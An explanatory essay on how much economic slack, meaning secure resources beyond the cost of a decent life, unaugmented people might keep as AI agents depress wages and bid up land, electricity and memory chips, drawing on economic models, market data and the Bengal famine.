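# Economic slack for unaugmented people in an economy of advanced AI

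## What does "slack" mean here, and who would need it?

Most adults today live on what they earn from work. That may change if AI agents, meaning AI systems that plan, buy, sell and act for long periods with little human direction, come to do most of the producing, trading and bidding. Many people might then be unable to find a job that pays enough to live on. Some could try to keep up by raising their abilities with brain implants, genetic changes or similar means, but others would be unwilling or unable to. Whether these unaugmented people could still live decently depends on what they can count on without competing for it, such as a pension, a house, some shares, or a public service to which they have a legal right. Slack is the amount by which these resources exceed the cost of a decent life.

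AI agents are still minor buyers. The consultancy Bain puts them at 0.4% of the world's e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value, according to iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026). Between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, shoppers placed about $20 million of agent orders through Link, the payments company Stripe's digital wallet. ENTER.CO's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026) reported that Stripe had processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days a year earlier. Shopping figures leave out AI's use inside firms, where its effect on paid work is easier to see. In *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, the Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook (2026) noted in February 2026 that demand for coders had already declined, though overall US unemployment stood at a low 4.3%.

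The labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, is the usual measure of how much people get from working. The rest goes to the owners of machines, software, buildings and land. A falling labour share does not by itself make workers poorer. If a country's income doubles from 100 to 200 while the labour share drops from 60% to 40%, total pay still rises from 60 to 80. Total pay falls only if machines replace workers faster than growth creates new demand for them. dw2blog's *Disbelieve?* (2024) describes how that might happen: automation creates new jobs, such as robot repair engineer, and robots then do most of those better too. *Life after work*, by Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all labour, also predicts low wages, yet expects people to be vastly wealthier than they are now. People could have low wages and still be wealthier, but only if they have some claim on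 the wealth other than a wage.

### Where the word comes from

Macroeconomists, management scholars and bloggers each use "slack" to mean something different, and the macroeconomists' meaning is the most likely to mislead.

In macroeconomics, slack is idle capacity. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2015) defines potential output as the most an economy can produce over a prolonged period without straining its capacity and raising the risk of inflation. Slack is the shortfall when actual output falls below potential, leaving workers and equipment underused. CBO estimates that US output averaged about 1¼% below potential from 1975 to 2009. CBS News uses a higher benchmark than CBO, measuring the gap from what the economy could produce with all labour and capital fully employed.

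Slack of this kind is bad for households, since it includes workers who cannot find jobs. It can also be absent when jobs are scarce. Cook warned that in an AI productivity boom growth could stay strong while unemployment rose, and that the rise "may not indicate increased slack". Lower interest rates might then add to inflation without doing much to help people who are out of work. An economy could run at full potential, with no slack in CBO's sense, while a large part of its population had no margin to live on.

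Management scholars use "slack" to mean spare resources inside an organisation. *Distinguishing Useful and Wasteful Slack*, a paper in *Operations Research*, quotes the standard definition from Bourgeois (1981), a "cushion of actual or potential resources" that lets an organisation adapt to pressure. It also cites an older idea from March and Simon (1958), that an organisation has slack when it pays people more than it must to keep them. Management researchers tend to see this cushion as useful because it absorbs shocks and leaves room for experiments, though some have found that performance improves with slack only up to a point and then worsens. Economists tend to call slack waste, arguing that the firm could make the same things with less.

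To settle the dispute, the paper defines waste as only the spending a firm could save while keeping both its output and its slack. What counts as waste therefore depends on what one agrees to value. A firm that supports people it no longer needs is wasteful if only output counts, but may waste nothing if their welfare counts too.

The third sense comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who defined slack as the absence of binding constraints on behaviour. A philosopher's essay, *Another look at slack*, defends that definition and makes it more exact. A law against sleeping under bridges applies to rich and poor alike, but it binds only the poor, because the rich would sleep at home anyway. People can escape a constraint if someone removes it, if they gain resources that shield them from it, or if they gain options for getting round it. For most people, the main such option is selling their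 labour. If AI takes that option away, they will have to rely on resources that shield them.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander applied the idea to competition in *Studies On Slack* (2020), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagines eyeless animals that could evolve an eye in three parts. An animal needs 1% more food for each part it has, and no part is useful until all three are in place. Under total competition, an animal with one part always loses to neighbours with none, so eyes never evolve. Under weaker competition, some of these animals survive long enough for their descendants to acquire the other parts. Alexander finds the same pattern in academic tenure and in the tariffs that protected Japanese carmakers while they developed their methods after the Second World War.

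In each of those cases the slack eventually brings a competitive advantage, because the animal evolves an eye and Toyota develops a better way of building cars. An unaugmented person in an economy of advanced AI may never become competitive, however much time they get. So Alexander's best argument for slack, that it helps in winning later, mostly does not apply to them. The case for giving people slack has to rest on the lives they lead with it, and has to hold even if rivals gain by spending nothing on them.

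### Household slack

Household slack is a person's secure resources divided by the cost of the decent-life basket. The basket holds the goods, space, energy, care and services that a good ordinary life requires, at current market prices. Secure resources are whatever a person receives without having to outcompete anyone. They consist of pensions, income from property, and any floor, meaning a guaranteed minimum of money, goods or services. Two widely discussed ways to add to them are universal basic income, a regular unconditional cash payment to everyone, and universal basic capital, a stake in productive assets that pays everyone an income.

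Wages mostly do not count, because they stop when the employer finds a cheaper way to do the job. Suppose an employee earns $60,000, has no savings, and could claim $12,000 a year in benefits after losing the job. If the basket costs $20,000, this strict measure gives them a ratio of 0.6, even though they live comfortably while the job lasts. Many working households in rich countries are probably in a similar position. The ratio shows how they would fare if employers no longer wanted their labour.

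"Secure" also needs defining. *Another look at slack* uses an old example from political philosophy, the slave master who lets his slaves do as they please but could change his mind tomorrow. The slaves face few actual constraints, but they are still not free. A payment that a government or company can withdraw at will has some of the same weakness, so $30,000 from that source is worth less than $30,000 from a pension with strong legal protection.

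The ratio can fall even while most things get cheaper, as an example with invented figures shows. A person has a secure income of $30,000 and a basket that costs $20,000. Half of the basket's cost goes on fixed resources, meaning things that investment cannot multiply, such as land in a given place, and half goes on goods and services that firms can produce in any quantity. Suppose fixed resources triple in price, perhaps because AI-run businesses bid for them, and automation cuts the price of everything else by 80%.

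| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed resources | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Reproducible goods and services | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Decent-life basket | $20,000 | $32,000 |
| Secure income | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Household slack | 1.5 | 0.94 |

The person has gone from a comfortable margin to a shortfall of $2,000 a year, even though food, clothes and machines now cost a fifth of what they did. Further price cuts of this kind would hardly help, because fixed resources now make up 94% of the basket. If every reproducible good became free, the ratio would rise only to 1.0, which leaves no margin. With the 80% price cut in place, the person would break even if fixed resources cost 2.8 times their original price.

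For other numbers, let *f* be the share of the basket spent on fixed resources, *g* the factor by which their price changes, and *h* the factor for everything else. The new ratio is the old one divided by *f* × *g* + (1 − *f*) × *h*. In this example, the new ratio is 1.5 ÷ (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 1.5 ÷ 1.6. After the same price changes, a household that spends only a fifth of its basket on fixed resources would be better off, with a ratio of about 2.0.

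A basket with fixed quantities exaggerates people's loss when land gets more expensive, because they adjust by taking smaller homes or moving somewhere cheaper. If the person in the example used a third less of the fixed resources, the new basket would cost $22,000 and the ratio would be 1.36. But how much less space a person can have and still live decently is a judgement that can't be calculated, and moving helps only while cheaper places exist.

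Owning fixed resources protects slack more than thrift does. Suppose that $10,000 of the original $30,000 was economic rent, meaning income from owning something scarce beyond what it takes to bring it into use. If that rent triples along with the price of fixed resources, total income grows to $50,000 and the ratio rises slightly, to 1.56. The landowner ends up a little better off, while the same price change pushes a tenant's ratio below 1.

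A single ratio for a whole life also hides bottlenecks. *Another look at slack* argues that slack depends on the tightest constraint, so extra resources add none unless they loosen it. Someone with a ratio of 2 who cannot get a doctor, or a home near their family, at any price is worse off than the ratio implies.

### System slack

System slack is how much a firm or a state can spend on people without being driven out by rivals. Suppose a firm sells a product for $100 that costs it $90 to make, including a normal return for its investors. It can spend up to $10 a unit on generous pay, on staff it no longer needs, or on the town around its factory. If a competitor starts selling the same product for $92, the firm's slack falls to $2 a unit. A state's slack is harder to measure, but it is also limited if taxpaying companies can leave or a hostile neighbour is spending similar sums on weapons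 instead.

A system can have slack while some households in it have little. A comment under *Moloch and multi-level selection*, an essay on competition between groups, gives the example of an employee who has plenty of slack at work, because the company judges results over five years, but needs this year's bonus to pay off loans. Similarly, a rich state can have ample slack and choose to spend nothing on its poor. But people with little property depend on a state's promises, and a state that has run out of slack cannot keep those promises for long, even if it made them sincerely.

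### The people concerned

An unaugmented person, as defined above, is anyone who has not raised their abilities by changing their own brain or body. Using an AI agent as a tool does not count as augmentation. The question therefore concerns practically everyone alive in 2026 and, later, whoever has not upgraded. People have different reasons for not upgrading, so they would need different kinds of help.

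Some people would refuse augmentation because they object on religious grounds, fear the surgery, or simply prefer to stay as they are. dw2blog lists "simplify" and "enhance" as separate responses to automation, among six, and whole communities could easily choose to simplify. People who refuse raise the most awkward question of fairness, because others can reply that they turned down a way to earn a living. That reply is weaker if the alternative to an implant is destitution. *Another look at slack* warns that removing a constraint can leave people with less slack if they must then compete in ways that were closed to everyone before. A new upgrade may likewise expose people who don't want it to more competition.

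Other people would upgrade if they had the money. A ratio below 1 keeps them unaugmented, because someone who cannot cover the basket cannot save for an implant, and without the implant they may not earn enough to start saving. Loans or subsidies could help them but would not help people who refuse to upgrade.

Young children, many of the very old, and the seriously ill would also need slack, because no upgrade would suit them, or not yet. They have always relied on other people's surplus. *Life after work* notes that children in traditional farming societies often helped on the farm from the age of five, because their families could not afford to let them be idle. Childhood as it now exists in rich countries became possible when household incomes rose far enough above bare need.

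The old and the ill also need a more expensive basket. In the example, adding $15,000 a year of care raises the cost of the basket to $35,000, before any prices change. The same secure income of $30,000 gives a ratio of 0.86, which is lower than the healthy person's ratio after the price of land tripled.

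## Could people still live on their wages?

Wages count for little in the strict measure of slack because an employer can stop paying them. This matters little to most people while they could find another job at similar pay. How much slack people will need therefore depends on whether wages still exceed the cost of the decent-life basket once AI can do most jobs.

In mid-2026 the American job market showed little sign of disruption. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June that the share of prime-age Americans in work was higher than at any time except around 2000. He also cited tracking by the Budget Lab at Yale, in which any effect of AI was hard to see. He said hiring of junior software developers was a little below trend, while demand for senior ones had if anything grown. His account of coding work was milder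 than the one Lisa Cook gave in February.

Patel put the labour share at the traditional round figure of about 60% of national income. Some measures show a decline over the past 20 to 30 years, but Imas cited work by Atkinson that finds no decline when the accounting rules are kept the same. All these figures come from an economy in which production still needs people at some stage. Even in computers and electronics, about half of the value added along the US supply chain still goes to labour, according to Philip Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics and the other guest on the podcast.

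### If machines could do any job

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, model what would happen to wages if a machine could do anything a worker can. Firms in the model combine capital with labour, which is the number of human workers plus the number of machine workers. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. Each additional worker adds a little less than the last, because the same factories and tools are shared among more workers.

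The first machine workers lower wages. Each adds to output but also makes labour more plentiful relative to capital, so existing workers lose some income and the owners of capital gain the same amount.

Investment can restore wages. If firms build factories and tools as fast as they add machine workers, every worker has as much equipment as before and earns the same wage, even though the human share of national income shrinks towards zero because machines do nearly all the work. However, Korinek and Stiglitz cite research suggesting that capital can take decades to catch up after a major labour-saving technology, and demand for human workers would typically dip in the meantime.

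The outcome changes if production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land. Machine workers and factories can both multiply, but each worker then has less land to work with. Wages fall, and the gains go to landowners. Workers can end up worse off even if their wages don't fall, because homes need land too. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of a city where wealthy owners take the sites near the centre and workers have to commute from the edge.

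They also identify a tax on land rent as a remedy. The tax would not reduce the amount of land, so a government could take part of the landowners' gain and give it to workers without shrinking the economy. In principle everyone could be better off, provided the government can collect the tax.

### The same argument in numbers

Suppose that output = *A* × land^0.3 × labour^0.7, where *A* is the level of technology. Landowners then receive 30% of income and labour receives 70%. Suppose also that output starts at 100, and that AI then multiplies the total supply of labour 1,000-fold while the amount of land stays the same.

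| | Before AI | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 1,000 and technology × 7.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 12,589 | 100,000 |
| Paid to people for work | 70 | 8.8 | 70 |
| Paid to owners of AI workers | 0 | 8,804 | 69,930 |
| Land rent | 30 | 3,777 | 30,000 |

The wage is proportional to labour^−0.3, so a 1,000-fold increase in labour cuts it to 0.126 of its starting level, a fall of about 87%. Rent is proportional to labour^0.7 and rises about 126-fold. Technology would have to improve by a factor of 1,000^0.3, or about 7.9, to bring the wage back to where it started.

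An employee who earned $60,000 would now earn about $7,600. Their pay would have stopped covering a $20,000 decent-life basket much earlier, when the supply of labour had grown about 39-fold, even if nothing in the basket had become more expensive.

Workers have lost 61 and landowners have gained 3,747, so a tax of 1.6% on land rent would make up the lost pay. Keeping workers in the same homes would cost far more. Suppose they had also been renting plots for their homes, for 14 out of their 70, and those rents rise 126-fold as well. They would then need 1,763 for the plots and 56 for everything else, and the tax would have to be about a third of all land rent, including the rent on the homes. Landowners would still be much richer than before.

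These effects depend heavily on land's exponent of 0.3, which is probably too high for a rich country where farming is a small part of output. With an exponent of 0.1 for land and 0.9 for labour, wages would halve instead of falling by 87%, and technology would only have to double to restore them. But the formula keeps land's share of income constant however scarce land becomes. Korinek and Stiglitz note that if other inputs are poor substitutes for land, land's share grows over time, which would push wages down further.

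The market wage can also fall so low that it would not buy enough food and care to keep a worker productive, and employers then gain nothing by hiring at that wage. Korinek and Stiglitz expect unemployment in that case, unless the state provides basic services.

### How likely are wages too low to live on?

In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence before 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical ones. A subsistence wage only keeps a worker alive, so the odds of wages falling below what a decent life costs must be higher.

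Barnett starts from the same diminishing returns. He accepts that AI could speed up innovation enough to keep wages rising for many years, but doubts this could last, because technology must eventually run into physical limits. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slowed, the number of AI workers would keep growing while the supply of land and energy stayed fixed. In an economy with only human workers, wages stop falling at subsistence, because hunger shrinks the workforce. With AI workers, wages could fall to the cost of running an AI, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person.

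These odds are one person's judgement, not the output of a model. The argument about physical limits also does little to support the nearer date, since Barnett thinks those limits are still far off. A crash before 2045 would instead require AI workers to multiply much faster than the railways, factories and other equipment they need. That is plausible because the world's computing capacity, unlike a railway network, doubles every few years, but AI might also help people build the equipment faster.

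Adding capital has raised wages throughout the industrial era, even as the power loom replaced weavers and the railway replaced wagon drivers. Critics of the forecast object that AI is also capital, since firms buy and own it. But wages rose because looms needed operators and because displaced weavers could move to work that no machine could do. If AI can also do the new work, an extra AI system competes with people as an extra worker would, whether or not economists call it capital.

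Another objection is that a civilisation near the limits of physics would be so rich that nobody would care about wages. Barnett largely agrees. He expects people to live comfortably on investments, government welfare and charity, and his forecast covers only what they could earn by working. The disagreement is about people with no such income. Needing food does not entitle them to the land that grows it, and an AI business might be able to outbid them for that land.

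Firms might prosper even if most people could not afford to buy anything. Imas concluded that automation is unlikely to shrink the economy, because that would require the owners of capital both to reach a hard limit on what they want to buy and to stop investing. Otherwise firms can keep selling to owners and to each other, so wages may keep falling without a collapse in sales to stop them.

Economists have not converged since Barnett wrote. Imas told Patel that a new comparison of their labour-market forecasts found disagreement in every direction.

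### How much automation would it take?

Barnett's argument concerns AI that can do every job, but Korinek and Suh (2024) argue in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that wages could collapse earlier. Their model divides work into small tasks, ranked by how much computing a machine needs to perform them. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one does little to make up for another left undone. Automating a task raises wages by making production cheaper, but it also lowers them by crowding workers into the remaining tasks. Wages rise at first, then fall as the crowding effect becomes the larger of the two.

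Workers lose their advantage over machines when the automated share of tasks exceeds *K* ÷ (*K* + *L*), where *K* is the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour. With ten units of capital per unit of labour, the threshold is 10/11, or 91% of tasks. In Korinek and Suh's illustration of that case, wages rise until about 83% of tasks are automated and then fall by about 85%. When wages reach their lowest point, almost a tenth of tasks still require people, but there are too many workers for the work that is left.

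Building more capital raises the threshold, so wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run. If the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by less than 9% a year, wages keep rising, and faster automation makes them rise faster. Between 9% and 18%, wages still rise, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18%, wages collapse. Growth of 18% a year is far outside the experience of rich countries, so the real thresholds may be much lower. If capital could grow by only 4% a year, the same formulas would give thresholds of 2% and 4%.

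Korinek and Suh's simulated scenarios differ mainly in how fast the tasks that only humans can do are automated. When 1% of the remaining tasks are automated each year, output and wages grow by roughly 2% a year, much as they have over the past century. When all tasks are automated within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. When full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth scenario, many tasks are automated quickly and the rest slowly, and wages collapse but start to recover around year nine, once investment has caught up.

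The starting values in the simulations imply an initial wage of about 1.40, which falls by 64% to 0.5 in the collapse. A fall of that size would cut a $60,000 salary to about $21,400, just above the $20,000 basket, with no growth afterwards.

Fixed resources worsen the outlook in this model too. When Korinek and Suh assign 10% of income to a fixed input such as minerals, wages peak after about 10 years even in the slowest scenario, and labor stops being scarce after 25. Without the fixed input, wages in that scenario rise forever. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could bring workers significant gains, though society would give up a growing part of its output. Reserving enough jobs for people, such as judge and priest, could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything.

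### Comparative advantage and the horse

Many economists take comfort from the principle of comparative advantage. *What will remain for people to do*, a paper on the website of Columbia University's Knight Institute, uses it to argue that even if machines are better at every task, it is more efficient to leave people the tasks at which they are least far behind.

The principle guarantees that there is a useful trade to make, but it does not set the price. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can tidy ten rooms or write 100 reports, while a person can tidy one room or write one report. The person should tidy, because in the time it takes to tidy a room, they could write only one report, while the AI could write ten. But no customer will pay the person more for a room than it would cost to have the AI tidy it. If an hour of the AI's time sells for $500, the person can earn up to $50 an hour.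 If AI becomes so plentiful that an hour sells for $1, the most they can earn is 10 cents an hour.

Human pay is therefore safer while AI computing is scarce, as it is now. Patel noted in June that renting an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had appeared since. Korinek and Suh expect computing to earn very high returns until firms have built enough of it, which may take a long time. After that, they expect it to earn the same returns as any other capital.

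Employers may also find people hard to fit into production at any wage. Patel suggested that firms would design production around AI systems that work thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people cannot follow. Trammell agreed, adding that a person doing a tenth of a job could reduce the speed or quality of the rest.

The standard analogy is the working horse, whose numbers in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the railways arrived, and fell below two million by 1924, according to a passage quoted in The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. There was always a wage at which the horses could have kept their jobs, but it would not have paid for their feed. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) uses the same comparison to show how a worker can keep a comparative advantage and still lose most of their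 economic value.

The comparison with horses works better as a warning about wages than as a forecast of what will happen to people. Horses owned nothing and could not vote, and their owners decided how many to breed. People can live on property, or on payments they voted for, after their labour has lost its market value. Buyers of horses' work also cared only that the ploughing or haulage got done, whether by a horse or a tractor. Customers sometimes do care whether a person or a machine serves them, and the strongest argument that wages will last depends on how much extra they will pay for a person.

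### Work that people value because a person does it

Korinek lists eight reasons why employers and customers might still want people after AGI. He expects four of them to fade: the time it takes to build and install machines, unwritten know-how, distrust of machines, and laws that require a human doctor or judge. The other four are more fundamental. Customers may want real human connection, as with a therapist, or may want a performer they can identify with. Religious believers may insist on a human priest, and AI systems may need people to tell them what people value. Korinek thinks even these may weaken as AI improves.

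The economist Imas is more hopeful in *What will be scarce?* He expects that when AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people will spend much of the money this frees up in the "relational sector", where the human element is part of the value. He includes teaching, nursing, childcare and hospitality in this sector, as well as the arts. Spending shifted away from food in a similar way. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, because people ate only so much more as they got richer and spent the rest of their money on other things. Imas cites an estimate that over 75% of such shifts between sectors come from rising incomes, and most of the rest from changing prices.

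Imas's experiments tested whether buyers care who made a product. In one, people bid for art prints described as made by a person or by AI. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to that of an AI-made one. The result supports the idea that buyers see AI products as endlessly reproducible, but art prints are very different from services such as night nursing. Imas acknowledged in June that economists do not yet have the data to say which services customers would pay extra to receive from a person.

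Trammell expects most of the money to go to new products, though he concedes that it could go either way. He imagines a Mongolian centuries ago who expects that once people have all the horses, yoghurt and yurts they want, they will spend the rest of their income on singers. People became vastly richer, but they spent the money on new kinds of goods, and the share going to singers stayed negligible. He also points out that people who never tire of accumulating capital will save more, so they may end up owning most of the wealth and spending little of it on other people's services.

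In reply, Imas accepts that the labour share may fall. He argues only that human work will remain a substantial part of a rich economy, and notes that the more relational sectors already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. He is less confident about developing countries, which have grown by making commodities for richer countries.

Even if Trammell is right about the share, wages need not collapse. In the land-and-labour example, output rises to 12,589, so people would earn their original 70 if customers spent 0.56% of that output on services from people. But rents rise 126-fold, so to stay in the same homes as well, people would need to earn about 1,819, or 14% of output. Modest demand for services from people could therefore pay for their food and clothes, but whether they could afford to live near their customers would depend on the price of land.

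## Could AI buyers price people out of land, power and goods?

The amount a wage or pension will buy depends on who else is bidding. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, models what would happen if the other bidders were machines. Economists normally treat people as agents who work and consume, and machines as objects that firms buy. Korinek's model treats them alike, so both absorb resources and supply labour in return. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he told the Darden School of Business. Both multiply if they get more than their upkeep and dwindle if they get less.

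AI systems could price people out even if they had no wishes of their own. If the operator of a data centre spends its earnings on more data centres, the price of electricity rises much as it would if a new population had moved in. Korinek applies the same reasoning to rich people who enhance their minds and bodies, since they could also absorb a growing share of resources and leave everyone else to compete for the rest.

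Machines already absorb a good deal of what the economy produces. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, Korinek (2019) put human consumption at 68% of US domestic spending in 2018 and investment, which he used as a proxy for what machines absorb, at 18%. He thinks 18% is much too low because firms record most spending on AI as a running cost rather than as investment.

### People and machines on the same land

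The simplest version of the model uses the land-and-labour formula from the earlier wage example, with *α* as the exponent of land and 1 − *α* as that of labour. Labour here is *a* × people + *b* × machines, where *a* and *b* are the amounts of work one person and one machine can do. Adding machines can make people richer, but only if a machine does at least 1 ÷ (1 − *α*) times as much work per unit of upkeep as a person, or 1.43 times if *α* is 0.3. Below this threshold, each machine uses up more than it adds, leaving less for people.

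Whether AI buyers price people out depends on who owns the land. Suppose that people start at bare subsistence, their number stays the same, and a machine with the same upkeep as a person does ten times the work. If people own all the land and add machines as long as each one raises output by at least its upkeep, the average income rises to about 28 times subsistence. Nearly all of it is rent, because the wage falls to a tenth of subsistence. If the land instead belongs to machines, or to owners who spend everything on more machines, the wage falls to about 7% of subsistence, and people without other income starve.

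In that second outcome, the machines produce only for one another. Power stations sell to chip factories, which sell to data centres, which run the power stations, so no firm needs a human customer. This would require machines that can do all the work, including building and repairing more machines, and such machines don't exist yet.

Korinek also argues that people would survive endless growth in machine productivity if they kept ownership of everything scarce, if machines had no use for the scarce things that go into human goods, or if machines needed something only people can make. Humanity as a whole currently owns everything, but that does not protect the many individuals who own almost nothing. AI firms still depend on human engineers and electricians, though full automation would end that.

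People's remaining protection depends on how much the goods they buy overlap with the goods machines buy. Korinek expects the machines' goods to get cheaper faster, because people's goods take more human labour to produce. That gap might close if wages collapsed, since care and cooking would become cheap too. People would then mostly be paying for land and energy. In his lecture *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek predicted that wages would probably fall faster than energy prices, and pointed out that food takes a lot of energy to produce.

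### Memory chips

Phones and data centres already compete for memory chips, including DRAM, which holds data while a program runs, and NAND flash, which stores it long term. AI orders and multiyear contracts tie up about half of memory makers' capacity, according to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026), which reported market research firm IDC's December forecast.

| | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (forecast) |
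|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Average phone price | about $455 | $586 | $682 |
| PCs shipped | about 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

Shipments of phones under $200 are falling fastest, from 533 million in 2025 to a forecast of about 180 million in 2027. Memory makes up over 65% of the component cost of the cheapest phones (IDC, *Smartphone Market Insights*, 2026), so their makers cannot absorb a jump in memory prices. The loss falls mostly on poorer countries. IDC expects 2027 shipments to drop by 20.1% in the Middle East and Africa but only 3% in the United States (Bez Kabli, *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million*, 2026).

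AI is the main cause, but in May IDC (2026) also blamed the war between the United States and Iran for higher costs. The rise in the average price overstates what any one buyer faces, because the average goes up when cheap models disappear, even if no maker changes a price. IDC assumes that the big brands will raise their prices by 10% to 30%. The forecasts are also uncertain. In August IDC expected the average price to rise by about 7% in 2027, but it now expects 16.5%. The rival firm Counterpoint forecasts a fall in shipments only half as large as IDC's.

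Memory is in short supply even though production is growing. In January, @IT's *「安価なメモリ」の時代は終焉へ* reported that IDC expected DRAM output to grow by 16% in 2026 and NAND output by 17%. Makers moved production lines to the more profitable memory that AI uses, and the American manufacturer Micron announced in December 2025 that it would leave the consumer business. Phone buyers are getting less memory because data centres pay more.

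The loss is small for a household in a rich country. A phone that costs $131 more and lasts three years adds $44 a year to its spending, or 0.2% of a $20,000 decent-life basket. Someone who could just afford a $90 phone may have to go without one, and so lose mobile banking or a way to find work.

### Electricity

The effect on power bills is harder to measure because prices also depend on fuel, weather and the age of the grid. Data centres use about 4.5% of US electricity, and Berkeley Lab expects their share to reach 9.5% to 15% by the end of the decade, according to *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026).

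Some of the most detailed figures come from PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions in advance to pay power plants for being available at peak times. Its independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates how much data centres add to the cost by working out what the auctions would have cost without them. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes 46.2% of the cost of the last four auctions, or $29.4 billion, to data centres.

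Wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, up from $76.16 a year earlier. It would have cost $103.40 without the data centres' effect on the auctions. The difference, about $11, is a tenth of the total and 29% of the rise. The estimate excludes any effect on the price of the energy itself, which accounted for about 60% of the rise.

In the December 2025 auction, the monitor traced $6.5 billion to data centres, and Utility Dive reported that about $6.2 billion of it was for centres not yet built. Households can therefore face higher bills years before an AI system uses any of the power.

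The effect is smaller nationally. Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimate that existing data centres have raised wholesale power prices by 3% to 5%. They think the increase could reach 20% by 2028 with moderate building, and 50% if developers build everything they propose and use it heavily. Wholesale power makes up about half of a retail bill, so household bills would rise by roughly half these percentages.

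Researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania studied retail power prices at 42 utilities. They attributed about 4% of the rise in household prices and about 15% of the rise in industrial prices between 2020 and 2025 to new data centres, according to Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*.

Watten, Bistline and Blanford find in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) that data centres lowered household electricity prices between 2015 and 2024, and estimate that data-centre growth cut the average household's price by 6% between 2019 and 2024. A utility has to recover the cost of its lines and plants however much electricity it sells, so a large new customer can reduce everyone else's share.

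To separate cause from coincidence, they used the length of interstate highway planned in each state in 1947, which should influence where data centres go without otherwise affecting power prices. That assumption is debatable, and planned highway length only weakly predicts where data centres are. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, a research institute that electric utilities largely fund. Their result is consistent with the PJM figures, because demand was flat and the grid had spare capacity for most of the period they studied. They warn that the effect could reverse if supply runs short, as it has in PJM.

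The bill also depends on how regulators divide the cost. A Cornell study of four US grids, reported in CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income*, found that households caused just under $3.5 billion of transmission spending in 2025 but paid more than $16 billion. Data centres caused $8.25 billion and paid about $3 billion. The usual formulas charge customers by past consumption, and an unopened data centre has none. Charging new centres for their own capacity, which PJM's monitor recommends, would shift part of this cost to them without requiring new power plants.

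If PJM's extra $11 per megawatt-hour were passed on to households in full, a home using 10,800 kilowatt-hours a year would pay about $120 more a year. Together with the more expensive phone, that would reduce a household's slack from 1.5 to 1.49. These cases show that AI demand can take goods away from people with less money, but so far it has barely reduced the slack of a typical American household.

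### Land and water

Land would matter far more, because everyone needs it and its supply is fixed. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which covering farmland with solar panels for machines becomes more profitable than farming it, and people eventually can no longer compete for food. This scenario illustrates Korinek's machine-only outcome.

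The present scale is nowhere near that. Developers have announced 38.9 gigawatts of data centres in Texas by 2030. Supplying them with solar power alone would take about 1.1 million acres, assuming about seven acres per megawatt and panels that average a quarter of their full output. That is less than 1% of Texas's roughly 125 million acres of farms and ranches. Demand would have to grow more than a hundredfold to take all of that land, and developers would probably turn to deserts, rooftops or nuclear power long before then.

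Data centres also consume water for cooling. Berkeley Lab estimated that they directly used about 66 billion litres in the United States in 2023, far less than 0.1% of the water the country withdraws from rivers and aquifers. But water is expensive to move, so the national share is a poor guide to the effect on a dry county where one large centre draws from the same aquifer as the town.

### The Bengal famine

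People can lose access to food even when there is a lot of it. The economist Amartya Sen argued this in *Poverty and Famines* (1981), using the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed between two and three million people. He estimated that Bengal had only about 5% less food that year than the average of the previous five years, and 13% more than in 1941, when there was no famine.

Sen attributed the famine to some people's buying power growing much faster than others'. Britain was fighting Japan from Bengal, and military spending brought a lot of money into Calcutta. Employers and the government secured cheap rice for the city's workers. In the countryside, the price of rice more than doubled between December 1942 and May 1943, while farm labourers' pay lagged far behind. Labourers, fishermen and craftsmen, who had to buy their rice, died in great numbers. Sharecroppers were as poor as many labourers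 but received part of the crop, and far fewer of them died.

Later scholars disputed the 5% figure. The economist Peter Bowbrick argued in 1986 that Sen had relied on poor crop statistics and that the shortage was much larger. The historian Mark Tauger (2003) pointed to a fungal disease that had devastated rice at research stations in 1942. The famine historian Cormac Ó Gráda also concluded that the harvest was seriously short and that the wartime government had failed to make up the gap. If they are right, Bengal is weaker evidence that people can starve without a shortage. Their criticism does not contradict Sen's account of who died. Whatever the size of the shortage, people whose incomes did not rise with the price of rice were the first to lose their food.

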